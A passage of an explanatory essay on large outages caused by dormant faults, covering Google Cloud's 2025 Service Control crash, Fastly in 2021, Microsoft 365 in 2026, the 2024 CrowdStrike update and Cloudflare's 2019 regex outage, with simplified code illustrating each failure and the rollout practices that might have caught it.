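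On 29 May, Google added quota checks to Service Control and released the new version region by region. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change was made during the rollout. Each region therefore looked healthy, and the release moved on to the next. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares the fault to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout.

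At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with some fields accidentally left blank entered the database. In an early notice, Google (2025) called it an "invalid automated quota update". Google manages quotas globally, so the database copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the change, ran the new code for the first time and crashed.

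The crash was a null pointer error. A pointer is a value that tells a program where in memory to find a piece of data, and a null pointer leads nowhere. A program that tries to use the data anyway will normally crash. In a much simplified, invented version of the quota check, this could happen as follows:

```
limit = policy.limit
if requests > limit.maximum:
    refuse(request)
```

The first line takes the limit from the policy. If that field is blank, `limit` is null, and the second line crashes because it tries to read the maximum of something that doesn't exist. A few lines of error handling between the two could test for a blank limit, report the bad policy and skip the check, but Google's new code had none.

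Restarting didn't help, because each new copy of Service Control read the same policy and crashed again. The flight-plan program had been stuck in a similar loop, receiving the same plan after every restart. Without Service Control to approve them, requests to Google's services failed. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but the outage affected more than 70 cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet. Parametrix, an insurer that monitors over 7,000 online service providers, estimates in *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025) that about 16% of them had some disruption.

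### Forty minutes to switch off, three hours to recover

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new code came with a "red button", an emergency off switch. The button was ready to use about 25 minutes after the problem began and had taken effect everywhere within 40.

Smaller regions recovered first. By 12:48 p.m., two hours after the outage began, only us-central1 in Iowa, one of Google's larger regions, still had serious problems. So many copies of Service Control were restarting there at once that their requests overloaded the database that held the policies.

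Two Google engineers had explained this kind of overload nine years earlier, in *How to avoid a self-inflicted DDoS Attack* (Rensin and Hilton, 2016). Their example is a phone app that contacts its server every 15 minutes and, if that fails, tries again every minute. After a one-minute outage, the server receives twice its normal traffic, because the users who failed to connect try again alongside those who were due. After a 15-minute outage, every user's app is retrying each minute, so the server needs at least 15 times its normal capacity.

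The standard remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. Under exponential backoff, a program makes fewer attempts because it doubles its wait after each failure, from one minute to two, then four, up to some maximum. Jitter varies each wait at random to stop the attempts from all arriving together. A four-minute wait, for example, might last anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2 minutes. Service Control lacked randomised backoff, so engineers had to slow the restarts themselves and send some of the traffic to other databases.

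The missing backoff was a second dormant fault. It did little harm until many copies restarted together, which a careful rollout is designed to avoid. Hochstein suspects such faults are hard to test for because a system behaves differently while it is recovering.

Google says us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. This is probably the total time from the start of the outage, although ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* adds it to the first 40 minutes. Parametrix measured failure rates close to 100% in that region for 2 hours and 35 minutes, and Google reported in an early notice that the whole incident ended at 1:49 p.m., three hours after it began.

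For about the first hour, Google posted nothing on its public status page, because the outage had taken down the system behind it. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they got no warning from their own alarms either.

### Would a feature flag have caught it?

Google's report blames the lack of a feature flag as well as the missing error handling. A feature flag is a setting that determines whether a program uses a particular piece of code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes how a team can install new code with its flag off, turn it on for 1% of users and compare them with the rest. In the notation used above, a flag might look like this:

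```
if flag_is_on("new_quota_checks", project):
    run_new_checks(request)
```

Google normally turns flags on region by region and project by project, starting with its own internal projects. The red button was a weaker safeguard because it could turn the new code off but did not introduce it gradually. *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) suggests that the team either thought the button was enough protection or didn't realise that the new code wasn't running during the rollout.

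According to Google, a flag would have exposed the fault "in staging", which usually means a test copy of the system. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, given that the fault had been in the real system for two weeks without appearing. The crash required both the new code and a policy with blank fields, and a flag controls only the code. If Google had first turned on the new checks for its internal projects, and all their policies had been complete, the checks would have worked. Google would then have extended them to everyone, and the blank fields would have caused the same outage.

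Google may mean that turning on the flag would have led engineers to try the new checks with a test policy, which would at least have run the code. But people trying out a new feature tend to fill in the fields properly, and the blank fields on 12 June were unintentional, so a test policy might not have included them.

A flag could still have limited the damage if the new checks had been on in only one region on the morning of 12 June. The bad policy would then have reached every region but crashed Service Control in just one. However, Hodgson recommends removing most flags of this kind within a week or two, and the code had arrived two weeks earlier, so the new checks might well have been on everywhere by then.

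Flags also bring risks. Engineers have to test the program with the flag on and off, and old flags pile up if nobody removes them. Hodgson cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million partly because it managed its flags badly. Even removing a flag can cause an outage, as happened in September 2026 at Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers. According to slabb's *The status page was green while apps crashed. The postmortem explains why*, a clean-up that had passed its tests retired one obsolete flag and sent a malformed configuration to iPhone apps. Three minutes later it had reached a wide range of apps, which began crashing when people opened them.

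### What Google promised to change

Google froze all changes to Service Control and promised seven longer-term repairs:

- Separate Service Control's functions so that requests can still go through if one check fails.
- Audit every system that uses globally copied data, and send such data out in stages.
- Put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default.
- Improve testing and automated code analysis so that programs handle errors correctly.
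- Make sure systems use randomised backoff.
- Give customers information sooner during an outage.
- Keep monitoring and status pages working when Google Cloud is down.

Congdon considers the second repair the most important, and the details of the outage support this. Service Control crashed as soon as it read the bad policy, so if Google had sent the policy to one region first, the problem would have been obvious there within minutes. This would have worked even without a feature flag, and even if nobody had foreseen blank fields. The code had passed its rollout because the trigger was absent, and Google then released the policy that supplied the trigger without a staged rollout. Instant configuration changes have also caused outages at Cloudflare.

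The drawback of staging the data is that regions would briefly apply different quotas. Some regions might still enforce a customer's old limit just after it had been raised. Hochstein wonders whether such inconsistencies will cause a future outage. They might, but for most quota changes a short delay seems worth accepting for a chance to stop a bad change.

The first repair needs more care. Engineers say a check "fails open" if it lets requests through when it breaks, and "fails closed" if it blocks them. If a quota check fails open, some customers may use more than their share for an hour. But Service Control also checks permissions, and if those checks failed open, strangers might be able to read private data. Separating the checks would let Google choose which ones fail open.

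Google had a related failure eight months later, on 27 February 2026. Google Cloud (2026) attributes it to a configuration change in the safety filter for its Gemini AI models, which enabled code paths that failed on certain requests. The filter lost capacity, and customers received errors for almost two hours, until engineers restored the old configuration. Google promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts.

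### One customer's settings: Fastly in 2021

Fastly, a company that delivers web pages and other content for many websites, had a similar outage on 8 June 2021. According to the company's account, Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*, Fastly had begun deploying software on 12 May with a fault that only a particular customer configuration could trigger, and only under certain circumstances. The fault stayed dormant for 27 days, until one customer made a valid settings change that met the conditions and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors.

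Fastly's monitoring detected the problem within a minute, at 09:48 UTC. Engineers identified the customer configuration responsible at 10:27 and then disabled it. Rockwell says 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes, or by 10:36. But the timeline in the same summary shows services only beginning to recover at 10:36, with most back by 11:00, so customers may have waited somewhat longer than 49 minutes. Disabling the configuration removed the trigger but not the fault, and Fastly began deploying a permanent fix at 17:25.

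Google could have rejected its policy as defective, but the Fastly customer's settings were valid, so a check for invalid settings would have let them through. Fastly could try each customer's new settings on a few machines first, but this would delay every change, including urgent ones. Rockwell instead emphasises isolation, which for Fastly means stronger barriers inside its platform. Failing to foresee the combination matters much less if one customer's settings can break only that customer's website.

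### Machines reached and code executed

A region-by-region release tracks how many machines have received a new version. Google's rollout was complete by that measure before 12 June, but the code that later failed had not run in any region. Fastly's fault also took almost four weeks to appear, far longer than Amazon's typical rollout takes.

Engineers can narrow this gap by counting how often the new code runs. Service Control could have recorded each use of the new quota checks, and the deployment system could have blocked the rollout to another region while the count was zero. Amazon's minimum number of requests has a similar effect if it counts requests that use the new code. Another method is "dark launching", which arc42's *feature toggles* describes as running new code in the live system but discarding its output. This tests the code on real data without sending wrong answers to customers.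 A crash could still bring down the server unless the new code runs separately from the old.

Running the code won't reveal the fault if the data never includes the trigger. Every line of the Zune's calendar loop had run many times before the player froze on the 366th day of the year. Google's new checks could have handled a million complete policies and then crashed on the first incomplete one. But a blank field is one of the easier triggers to guess. A tester could blank out one field of a valid policy at a time, which would take ten short tests for a policy with ten fields. Fastly's fault was probably harder to find this way, because it needed a particular set of valid settings as well as the right circumstances.

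## Load and hardware as trigger: the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. The defect that caused this had been running on Microsoft's servers worldwide for more than three months. A certain level of load triggered it, and the load depended on how many servers were working, which services were using them and the time of day in North America.

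The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. It also disrupted Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Copilot assistant, and reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft sent customers a preliminary report on 15 November, and Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of its workplace software, posted a shorter version on X the next day. Microsoft (2026) issued its final report on 20 November.

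### Waiting for a lock

Microsoft introduced the defect in July with a fix for an earlier problem. The fix was for its network gateway servers, which accept connections from users' devices and pass them to services such as Exchange Online. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used and was absent from standard Windows, so it could not have shown up on the many other computers running Windows.

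Under heavy load, the defect caused lock contention. A lock stops two tasks from changing the same data at once by making one wait until the other releases the lock. In Microsoft's servers, the waiting used up processor time and memory.

A hypothetical server shows why this depends on load and hardware. Suppose each request needs 10 milliseconds on one core, the part of a processor that works on one task at a time. One core can finish 100 requests a second. But for one of those milliseconds, each request holds a lock that only one request can hold at a time, so the whole server can never finish more than 1,000 requests a second, however many cores it has.

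A server with eight cores runs out of processor time at 800 requests a second, before it reaches the lock's limit. A server with 16 cores has enough processor time for 1,600, so the lock becomes the limit. If the larger server normally receives 800 requests a second at the busiest time of day, its load might change like this:

```
ordinary peak:                   800
14% of servers missing:          800 / 0.86        = 930
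15% more traffic:                800 × 1.15        = 920
both at once:                    800 × 1.15 / 0.86 = 1,070
```

Either change alone leaves the server below its limit. With both, the server receives 70 more requests each second than it can finish. After ten minutes, 42,000 requests are waiting, and each takes up memory. At a quieter hour, when the server normally receives 600 requests a second, the same two changes would raise the load only to about 800. An eight-core server that received half as much traffic as the larger one would also stay below its limit, even at the peak.

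Real lock contention can be worse than this because waiting tasks may use processor time to keep checking whether the lock is free. A large machine can then do less useful work than a small one.

### Three ordinary conditions

Only the 14% figure in the example comes from Microsoft. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service on 12 November. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, and the final report to planned maintenance. Both explanations may describe the same event, but the difference matters for testing because a company knows about its own maintenance in advance.

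The extra traffic came from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video-meeting service. Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems with different designs, so that a service can switch if one has trouble. Just after 01:00 UTC on 12 November (the evening of 11 November in New York), Teams traffic switched automatically from a gateway that was having trouble to the one that also carried Exchange Online. This increased the load on servers that had a dormant fault.

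The last condition was heavy traffic during the North American working day. The widespread failures began as that traffic approached its peak, about 15 hours after Teams had switched gateways.

Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. The preliminary report also said the service had enough spare capacity. That was presumably true of the software before July. After the update, a server could have spare processor time and memory at an ordinary peak and still be close to the load at which it would seize up.

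### Tests on smaller machines

The update had passed load tests, in which engineers send a system large amounts of artificial traffic to see whether it copes. The defect was worse on newer machines with more cores, and Microsoft admits in its preliminary report that these tests "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores" (quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix*, 2026).

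Microsoft typically tests updates on older systems to find out whether they will overload the weakest part of its cloud, as The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains. Software that needs too much memory or processor time will usually fail on a small machine first, so a pass there suggests larger machines are safe. Lock contention is an exception, because more cores mean more tasks competing for the same lock. Lamanna also said the simulated traffic in the laboratories did not match the conditions the servers later faced.

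The staged rollout used real servers and real traffic but found no problem. It took several weeks to cover the world, and the update then ran through more than three months of ordinary working days. The change passed its rollout because the trigger was absent. The gateway never had so much traffic on so few servers during the rollout or the months that followed.

Engineers could probably have found the fault during the canary stage by sending extra traffic to a few updated servers with many cores, until each was handling one and a half times its usual peak. In the invented example, that would be 1,200 requests a second, and the server would have fallen behind immediately. Some users would have had slow or broken connections, but the other servers could have taken over. A laboratory test on one of the newer machines could have found the fault without affecting users, provided the artificial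 traffic used the lock in the same way as real traffic.

Neither test requires predicting that Teams would switch gateways during maintenance. Microsoft considered the resulting load normal, so its engineers only needed to test each type of server up to its expected load.

Measuring how long tasks wait for locks might have given a warning even at ordinary load. At 800 requests a second, the invented server's lock is in use 80% of the time, although no request fails. If the previous version held the lock for a much shorter time, comparing the canary with the control would show the difference. But this measurement may be too specialised for a short list of canary metrics.

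### How rerouting spread the failure

Servers began to fail in some regions soon after Teams switched gateways, but the failures were isolated. Microsoft had little idea during those 15 hours that a larger problem was developing. Automatic rerouting probably hid the early failures from users, since it sent their traffic to a healthy server when another stopped responding.

As North American traffic grew, this protection made the outage worse, because each server that failed passed its load to others with the same defect and brought them closer to failure. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If the remaining fifth had received all the original traffic, each would have had five times its usual share. This was a common-mode failure, although the servers failed one after another instead of all at once.

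Microsoft divides its infrastructure into "capacity units", separated by gaps that should have kept the cascade from spreading between regions. The gaps did not stop it because of what Microsoft called "a separate issue", according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). So a second weakness turned what might have been a regional outage into a global one, much as the missing randomised backoff prolonged Google's 2025 outage.

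A limit on rerouting, like the one on automatic repairs in Azure's clusters in 2012, could also have helped. A gateway could refuse some connections when its healthy servers are close to capacity. Some users would lose access to their email, but the servers would keep working for everyone else.

### Why undoing recent updates had no effect

Engineers received a high-priority alert at 16:20 UTC. The load on the working servers was unusually high, which could have meant that users were sending more traffic. By 19:20 the engineers had established that total traffic had not risen and that load from the missing servers was shifting onto the rest. They restarted many servers, tried to bypass the components causing trouble and changed the settings or software on some machines. None of this had worked by 22:00.

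Undoing recent updates didn't help either, because the defect dated from July and was older than all of them. Lamanna said that rollback, feature flags and "flighting", Microsoft's term for releasing a change to one group of users after another, could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier. Restoring a server's complete June software would have removed the defect, but also every later improvement and security fix.

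Engineers instead wrote an update that restored only the affected part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. They probably began installing it about 15 hours after the alert, at roughly 07:30 UTC on 13 November. Slashdot describes the 15 hours as the time needed to develop and deploy the repair, but users were still having trouble almost nine hours later. Microsoft installed the update on one group of servers at a time and declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, after clearing the backlog of email.

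The age of the defect also made it harder to find. When a service breaks just after an update, the update is an obvious place for engineers to look. On 12 November, the most recent relevant events were a problem with Teams and a loss of capacity. Both were causes, but they wouldn't have led anyone directly to an update from July.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

The repair took so long partly because servers failed again as soon as they returned to service. Lamanna said in a statement, quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), that they were "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic". Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for a failure that affected so many servers.

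Bronson and colleagues described a general form of this problem in 2021 and called it a metastable failure. A temporary event overloads a system, and the effects of the overload sustain it after the event ends. They call the event a trigger even if it doesn't activate a defect in the code.

The invented server can enter such a state. After ten minutes of receiving 1,070 requests a second, it has 42,000 waiting, so a new request takes 42 seconds to reach the front. If traffic then returns to the usual 800 a second and every user waits patiently, the backlog shrinks by 200 requests a second and clears in three and a half minutes.

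But suppose users' email programs give up after 30 seconds and try again. Each request now arrives at least twice, so 800 a second becomes at least 1,600. The server can finish only 1,000, so the queue grows even though users are asking for no more than they did the day before. The server also spends much of its time answering requests that the email programs have already abandoned.

Adding a restarted server does little good if the waiting traffic immediately overloads it. Engineers usually solve this by turning most users away for a while. If they admit only 400 new requests a second, the server can handle the load even if each request is tried twice, for a total of 800. The queue shrinks, the retries stop, and engineers can gradually let everyone back in.

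Much of what Microsoft published fits this description. When the repair began to go out at about 2:30 a.m. in New York, the North American peak had long passed, but waiting traffic was still overwhelming the servers that engineers restarted. The gateway had also handled ordinary traffic with the same defective code for more than three months, which suggests that at a similar load it could work or stay broken, depending on whether it had already collapsed.

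The outage only partly fits the pattern of a metastable failure, because the defect remained in the code until Microsoft repaired it. In a purely metastable failure, reducing the load is enough to restore service without a code change. Microsoft both changed the code and brought servers back in groups, so the recovery doesn't show whether letting users back slowly would have been enough. Teams traffic may also have stayed on the gateway for part of the outage, in which case one of the original causes was still present during that time.

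Bronson and colleagues call a system "vulnerable" if it works normally but would not recover by itself from a large enough disturbance. The July update probably made the gateway vulnerable, or more vulnerable than it already was, by lowering the load at which servers seized up. Removing the defect lets servers handle as much load as before, but a different fault that disabled most of the gateway could still leave a lot of traffic waiting. Microsoft therefore also needs a reliable way to readmit users slowly after a broad failure. According to 365Fanatic, the company's planned improvements run into 2027, and some have no date yet.

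## Staged code and unstaged data: the CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to its customers' Windows computers, and the computers began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion, according to a statement in *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript of a September 2024 hearing.

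CrowdStrike sent the file to every customer at once, and it activated a dormant fault in code that the company had released in stages almost five months earlier.

### The sensor and its instructions

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called the sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new versions of the sensor, so the company also sends out data files, called channel files, with new patterns for the existing sensor to look for. Channel file 291 covers named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Most of this traffic is innocent, but attackers' tools use named pipes too. The July version of the file targeted some malicious pipes that CrowdStrike had recently observed, according to the company's *Technical Details* (2024).

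According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definitions file sets the number of fields in each type of rule, and CrowdStrike's engineers write rules to match. Before release, a program called the validator checks the rules against the definition. On the customer's computer, a part of the sensor called the interpreter reads the rules and compares them with activity there.

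CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Customers could also keep any of their machines one or two versions behind. Channel files were not staged. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day and sent them to all customers in one session. Even a server kept two sensor versions behind received every new channel file at the same time as the rest. CrowdStrike considered the files configuration, not code, and the same distinction left a gap in Cloudflare's rollouts.

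### Twenty values for 21 fields

Version 7.11 of the sensor, which became generally available on 28 February 2024, introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes. When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies the sensor, which passes a numbered list of values describing the event to the interpreter. The definitions file gave this type of rule 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

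In a simplified, invented form, the interpreter applied a rule like this:

```
for n in 1 to 21:
    if rule[n] != "*":
        compare(rule[n], inputs[n])
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any value, so if a field contains one, the program moves on without reading the value. Any other entry makes the third line fetch the value from the list. A wildcard in field 21 was therefore harmless, but any other entry there made the program read past the end of the list.

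On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules for named pipes, and one of them had a real criterion in field 21. Falcon's interpreter read past the end of its list of 20 pointers to the data, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It treated whatever the computer had stored next in memory as a 21st pointer. The interpreter did check that this pointer wasn't null, a check that Google's quota code lacked a year later, but the pointer passed because it was a meaningless address rather than a null. The computer tried to read from that address, found no valid memory and crashed.

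Falcon's interpreter ran in the kernel, the central part of the operating system, on which all other programs depend. An invalid memory access there can stop the whole computer, as it did in this case, whereas the same error in an ordinary application would have stopped only that application. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to cope with faulty content, but its error handling could not catch this kind of error.

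CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says more briefly that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. That mismatch already existed with earlier rules for named pipes, which also had 21 fields, but the July file was the first to make the interpreter read a value for the last one.

### Why every check passed

The software that built the sensor did not compare the number of values in the code with the number in the definition, so the mismatch entered version 7.11 unnoticed, and every later check missed it too.

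CrowdStrike tested the new type of rule on all supported versions of Windows, using the same 12 test cases, chosen to represent normal use. The test rules were filled in by hand, and every one had a wildcard in field 21. The tests confirmed that the sensor recorded the right activity and raised the right alerts. A single rule with a non-wildcard criterion in field 21 would have exposed the fault, but adding more cases with the wildcard would not have helped.

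Microsoft's certification programme also tests each new sensor extensively, using the channel files current at the time. None of those files had a criterion in field 21 either.

On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test to measure how the new rules affected the computer's performance and how many detections they produced. The test used a rule that matched any possible value, so that the sensor would report as much as possible. This tested the sensor's capacity but did little to test for this fault, because a rule that accepts everything doesn't need to read the values. Microsoft's load tests on small machines had a similar weakness in 2026.

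The first live rule went out on the same day as the stress test, and three more followed between 8 and 24 April. All four worked, and CrowdStrike later listed their success among its reasons for trusting the July file. But they also had a wildcard in field 21, so they showed only that the sensor could handle a wildcard there.

The validator was the last check before release. It checked the rule against the definition, which specified 21 values, so it accepted a rule that needed all 21. It never ran the rule in a real interpreter, which would have shown that the code did not match the definition. CrowdStrike's review attributes the failure to a bug in the validator, but the July rule did conform to the definition. The validator was built on the same mistaken assumption about the code that the rule's authors had made, so it could not catch their mistake.

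Meyers said the validator had been in use for over a decade. At 10 to 12 updates a day, that is about 40,000 updates without an incident of this kind. This record was little evidence that the July file was safe, because only four earlier live rules had used the new named-pipe type. The UK's flight-plan system had a similarly long record that included few, if any, inputs like the one that stopped it.

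The checks were less independent of one another than Meyers's description of the crash as a "perfect storm" suggests. The test cases, the stress test and the early live rules all left field 21 unread, and the validator used the definition that had caused the mismatch. Given the original mistake and the choice of a wildcard for the tests, it is not surprising that every check passed.

### Which staged release could have shown the fault

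The staged release of the sensor could not have revealed the fault, because the trigger was a rule with a real criterion in field 21, and customers received no such rule until 142 days after version 7.11 became generally available. A larger canary or several more months of bake time would not have helped. Customers who stayed two versions behind only received the fault later.

A staged release of the July file would very probably have revealed the fault. A computer with the new file crashed at the next relevant notification from Windows. Programs use named pipes in normal operation, so most canary machines would have failed quickly. The crash did not require a special date, a heavy load or an actual attack. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 computers and waited ten minutes, about as long as Meta's regional check takes, it might have crashed only those machines and spared millions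 of others.

The canary would still have needed monitoring that counted missing reports as failures, because a computer that crashes during startup can't send an error report. In Azure's 2012 outage, the software misidentified what had failed because it received no error message.

CrowdStrike could also have found the fault by loading the file on a test computer before sending it to customers. A staged release is still useful after such a test, because a file may fail only on a certain version of Windows or alongside another company's software.

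The file might have passed a staged release as well if the interpreter had worked slightly differently. If it had compared the fields in order and stopped at the first mismatch, it would have read field 21 only for a named pipe that had already matched the other 20 fields. If those fields described a rare attack tool, the canary machines would probably never have encountered one, and the computers would have crashed later, when an attacker used the tool.

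### Repairs by hand

Computers that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes were not affected. Withdrawing the file usually didn't help those that had already crashed, because they still had it on disk. The sensor loads early in start-up so that malicious software can't start before it. Many computers therefore crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download a corrected file.

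At first, somebody had to go to each machine, start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they often needed a long recovery key as well. Forrester's *The CrowdStrike Moment Calls For A Redefinition Of Business Resilience* describes technical staff "endlessly typing" these keys. A congressman from Mississippi said workers in rural areas might have waited days for the right person to arrive. CrowdStrike then produced a USB drive that deleted the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced a method that worked without anyone at the machine. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024).

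By 29 July, the number of sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

Google and Fastly could repair their own servers centrally, but CrowdStrike's file had disabled computers in thousands of other organisations. An automatic rollback would have stopped the file from spreading, but it would not have restarted the machines that had already crashed. A small first stage is especially important for such updates, because people may have to repair every machine in it by hand.

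### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike made or promised these changes within about a month:

- The software that builds the sensor checks that the code supplies as many values as the definition requires. It found no other type of rule with the same mismatch.
- The interpreter checks that a value exists before reading it.
- The sensor supplies all 21 values for named-pipe rules.
- Automated tests put a real criterion in every field of every type of rule.
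- The validator rejects rules that need more values than the sensor supplies.
- CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release, even if it belongs to a type that has already passed.
- New rules go out in stages, with bake time between them.
- Two outside companies review the sensor's code and CrowdStrike's release process.

The checks on the number of fields prevent a repeat of this mistake. The staged release is more valuable in the long run because it can also limit the damage from faults nobody has thought of, provided they activate in the early stages.

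Customers can now get new rules with the early adopters, wait for general availability, delay longer or refuse them altogether. Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, and he recommended the early group for test machines. A hospital could, for example, update a few office computers first and those in its operating theatres later. VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* also lists "content pinning" among the new controls. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into safe mode.

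Customer control has some drawbacks. Customers who delay an update go without the latest protection and rely on other people's machines to find the faults. If nearly everybody waited, the early group would be small and might not include the hardware and software on which a file fails. CrowdStrike therefore still has to run its own canary on a good mix of machines.

### The argument for instant updates

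CrowdStrike had a serious reason for sending its files out quickly. Meyers said that threats sometimes change "minute by minute", and an attacker with a new tool has an advantage until the sensor can recognise it. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports the company's figures for exploited software flaws that had public demonstration code. Attackers used 91% of the flaws CrowdStrike observed within 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 35 minutes. These figures concern flaws that software companies repair with patches, not detection rules, but they show how quickly attackers can act.

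However, former security officials and others warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

The need for speed is a weak reason to skip a ten-minute canary, even if it is a good reason to avoid a week-long rollout. CrowdStrike released a new update roughly every two hours, so it could have tried each one on a small group of machines before the next was ready. The July file doesn't seem to have been an emergency. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, it was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, which could probably have waited an hour. In a real emergency, the company could shorten the stages and keep the canary, as Amazon does.

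The industry had also had a warning in 2007, when a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, crashed Windows computers. According to Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding a way to restore computers automatically and removing code from the kernel. Meyers said in 2024 that he did not believe treating content updates like code was standard in the industry. If he was right, many of Symantec's competitors had not adopted its approach 17 years later.

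### Moving security software out of the kernel

Security companies put code in the kernel because there it can observe the whole computer, start early and resist attempts to disable it, and because some tasks run faster there. But kernel code can't fail and restart like an application. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) recommends keeping only a small data-collecting component in the kernel and reading content files outside it. With that design, the July file would probably have stopped the interpreter but left the computer running, with less protection.

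Meyers pointed out that programs outside the kernel can crash too, but agreed that the damage is then usually limited to the application. Swalwell suggested that Apple's tighter restrictions on kernel access might have prevented a similar incident on Macs. He may be right, but the July outage isn't evidence for this, because the Mac and Linux versions of Falcon don't use channel file 291.

Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer updates and ways of running security software outside the kernel. It then announced that members of its programme for security vendors would have to release all product updates gradually and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *Windows security*. The company also developed Quick Machine Recovery, which can remotely repair some computers that fail to start.

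The alternative to running security software in the kernel took longer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025, and the platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. It lets security products monitor and block activity involving files, processes and other parts of Windows without their own kernel code, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. But a CrowdStrike executive says the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so the company apparently plans to keep some of its code in the kernel.

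## Changes that skipped the rollout: Cloudflare in 2019 and 2025

Cloudflare runs a network of data centres that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages quickly and filtering out attacks. Like CrowdStrike, it used to send some security data to every machine at once. This contributed to three large outages, one in July 2019 and two in late 2025.

In the 2019 outage, a badly written search pattern in a new firewall rule overloaded the processors that handled web traffic. Cloudflare already had canaries, but the rule never went through them. The deployment system sent it straight to the whole network at 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, and the first alarm followed three minutes later. Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic, and the outage lasted 27 minutes, according to *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019).

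### The exemption for firewall rules

Cloudflare released its ordinary software in four steps. A new version went first to a location called DOG, which only employees used, and then to PIG (for "guinea pig"), which served some non-paying customers. It went next to three canary locations with a mix of customers, and then to the rest of the world. The process took hours or days.

Cloudflare had a separate written procedure for firewall rules, which allowed it to deploy them everywhere as soon as they passed automated tests. Quicksilver, its system for distributing settings, typically delivered them to every machine in more than 180 cities within about 2.3 seconds. Willison (2019), in *12th July 2019*, noted soon after the outage that the rules skipped most of the gradual rollout so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new threats.

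The rule was due to run in "simulate" mode, in which it examined real requests but blocked none, so that engineers could see how often it was wrong. This is a form of dark launching, which has the drawback that the new code still has to run. The mode protected customers from wrongly blocked requests, but it did not limit the processor time a rule could use.

Sending the rule to the DOG location first would probably have prevented the outage. The rule overloaded processors in cities worldwide within minutes, so the requests that slowed it down must have been common in ordinary traffic.

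### Backtracking

Firewall rules often use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text. In this notation, a full stop stands for any one character and an asterisk means "zero or more of these", so `.*` matches any run of characters, including none. The critical part of the 2019 rule was equivalent to this:

```
.*.*=.*
```

The pattern matches any characters, then any characters again, then an equals sign, then any characters. A single `.*` before the equals sign would match the same text with much less work.

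The program that applied the pattern gave each `.*` as much text as possible. If the rest of the pattern then failed to match, it took back one character and tried again, which is called backtracking. On the text `x=x`, it tried to divide the text in these ways before it found the equals sign where it needed one:

```
first .*    second .*    next character    result
x=x         (nothing)    (end of text)     fail
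x=          x            (end of text)     fail
x=          (nothing)    x                 fail
x           =x           (end of text)     fail
x           =            x                 fail
x           (nothing)    =                 match
```

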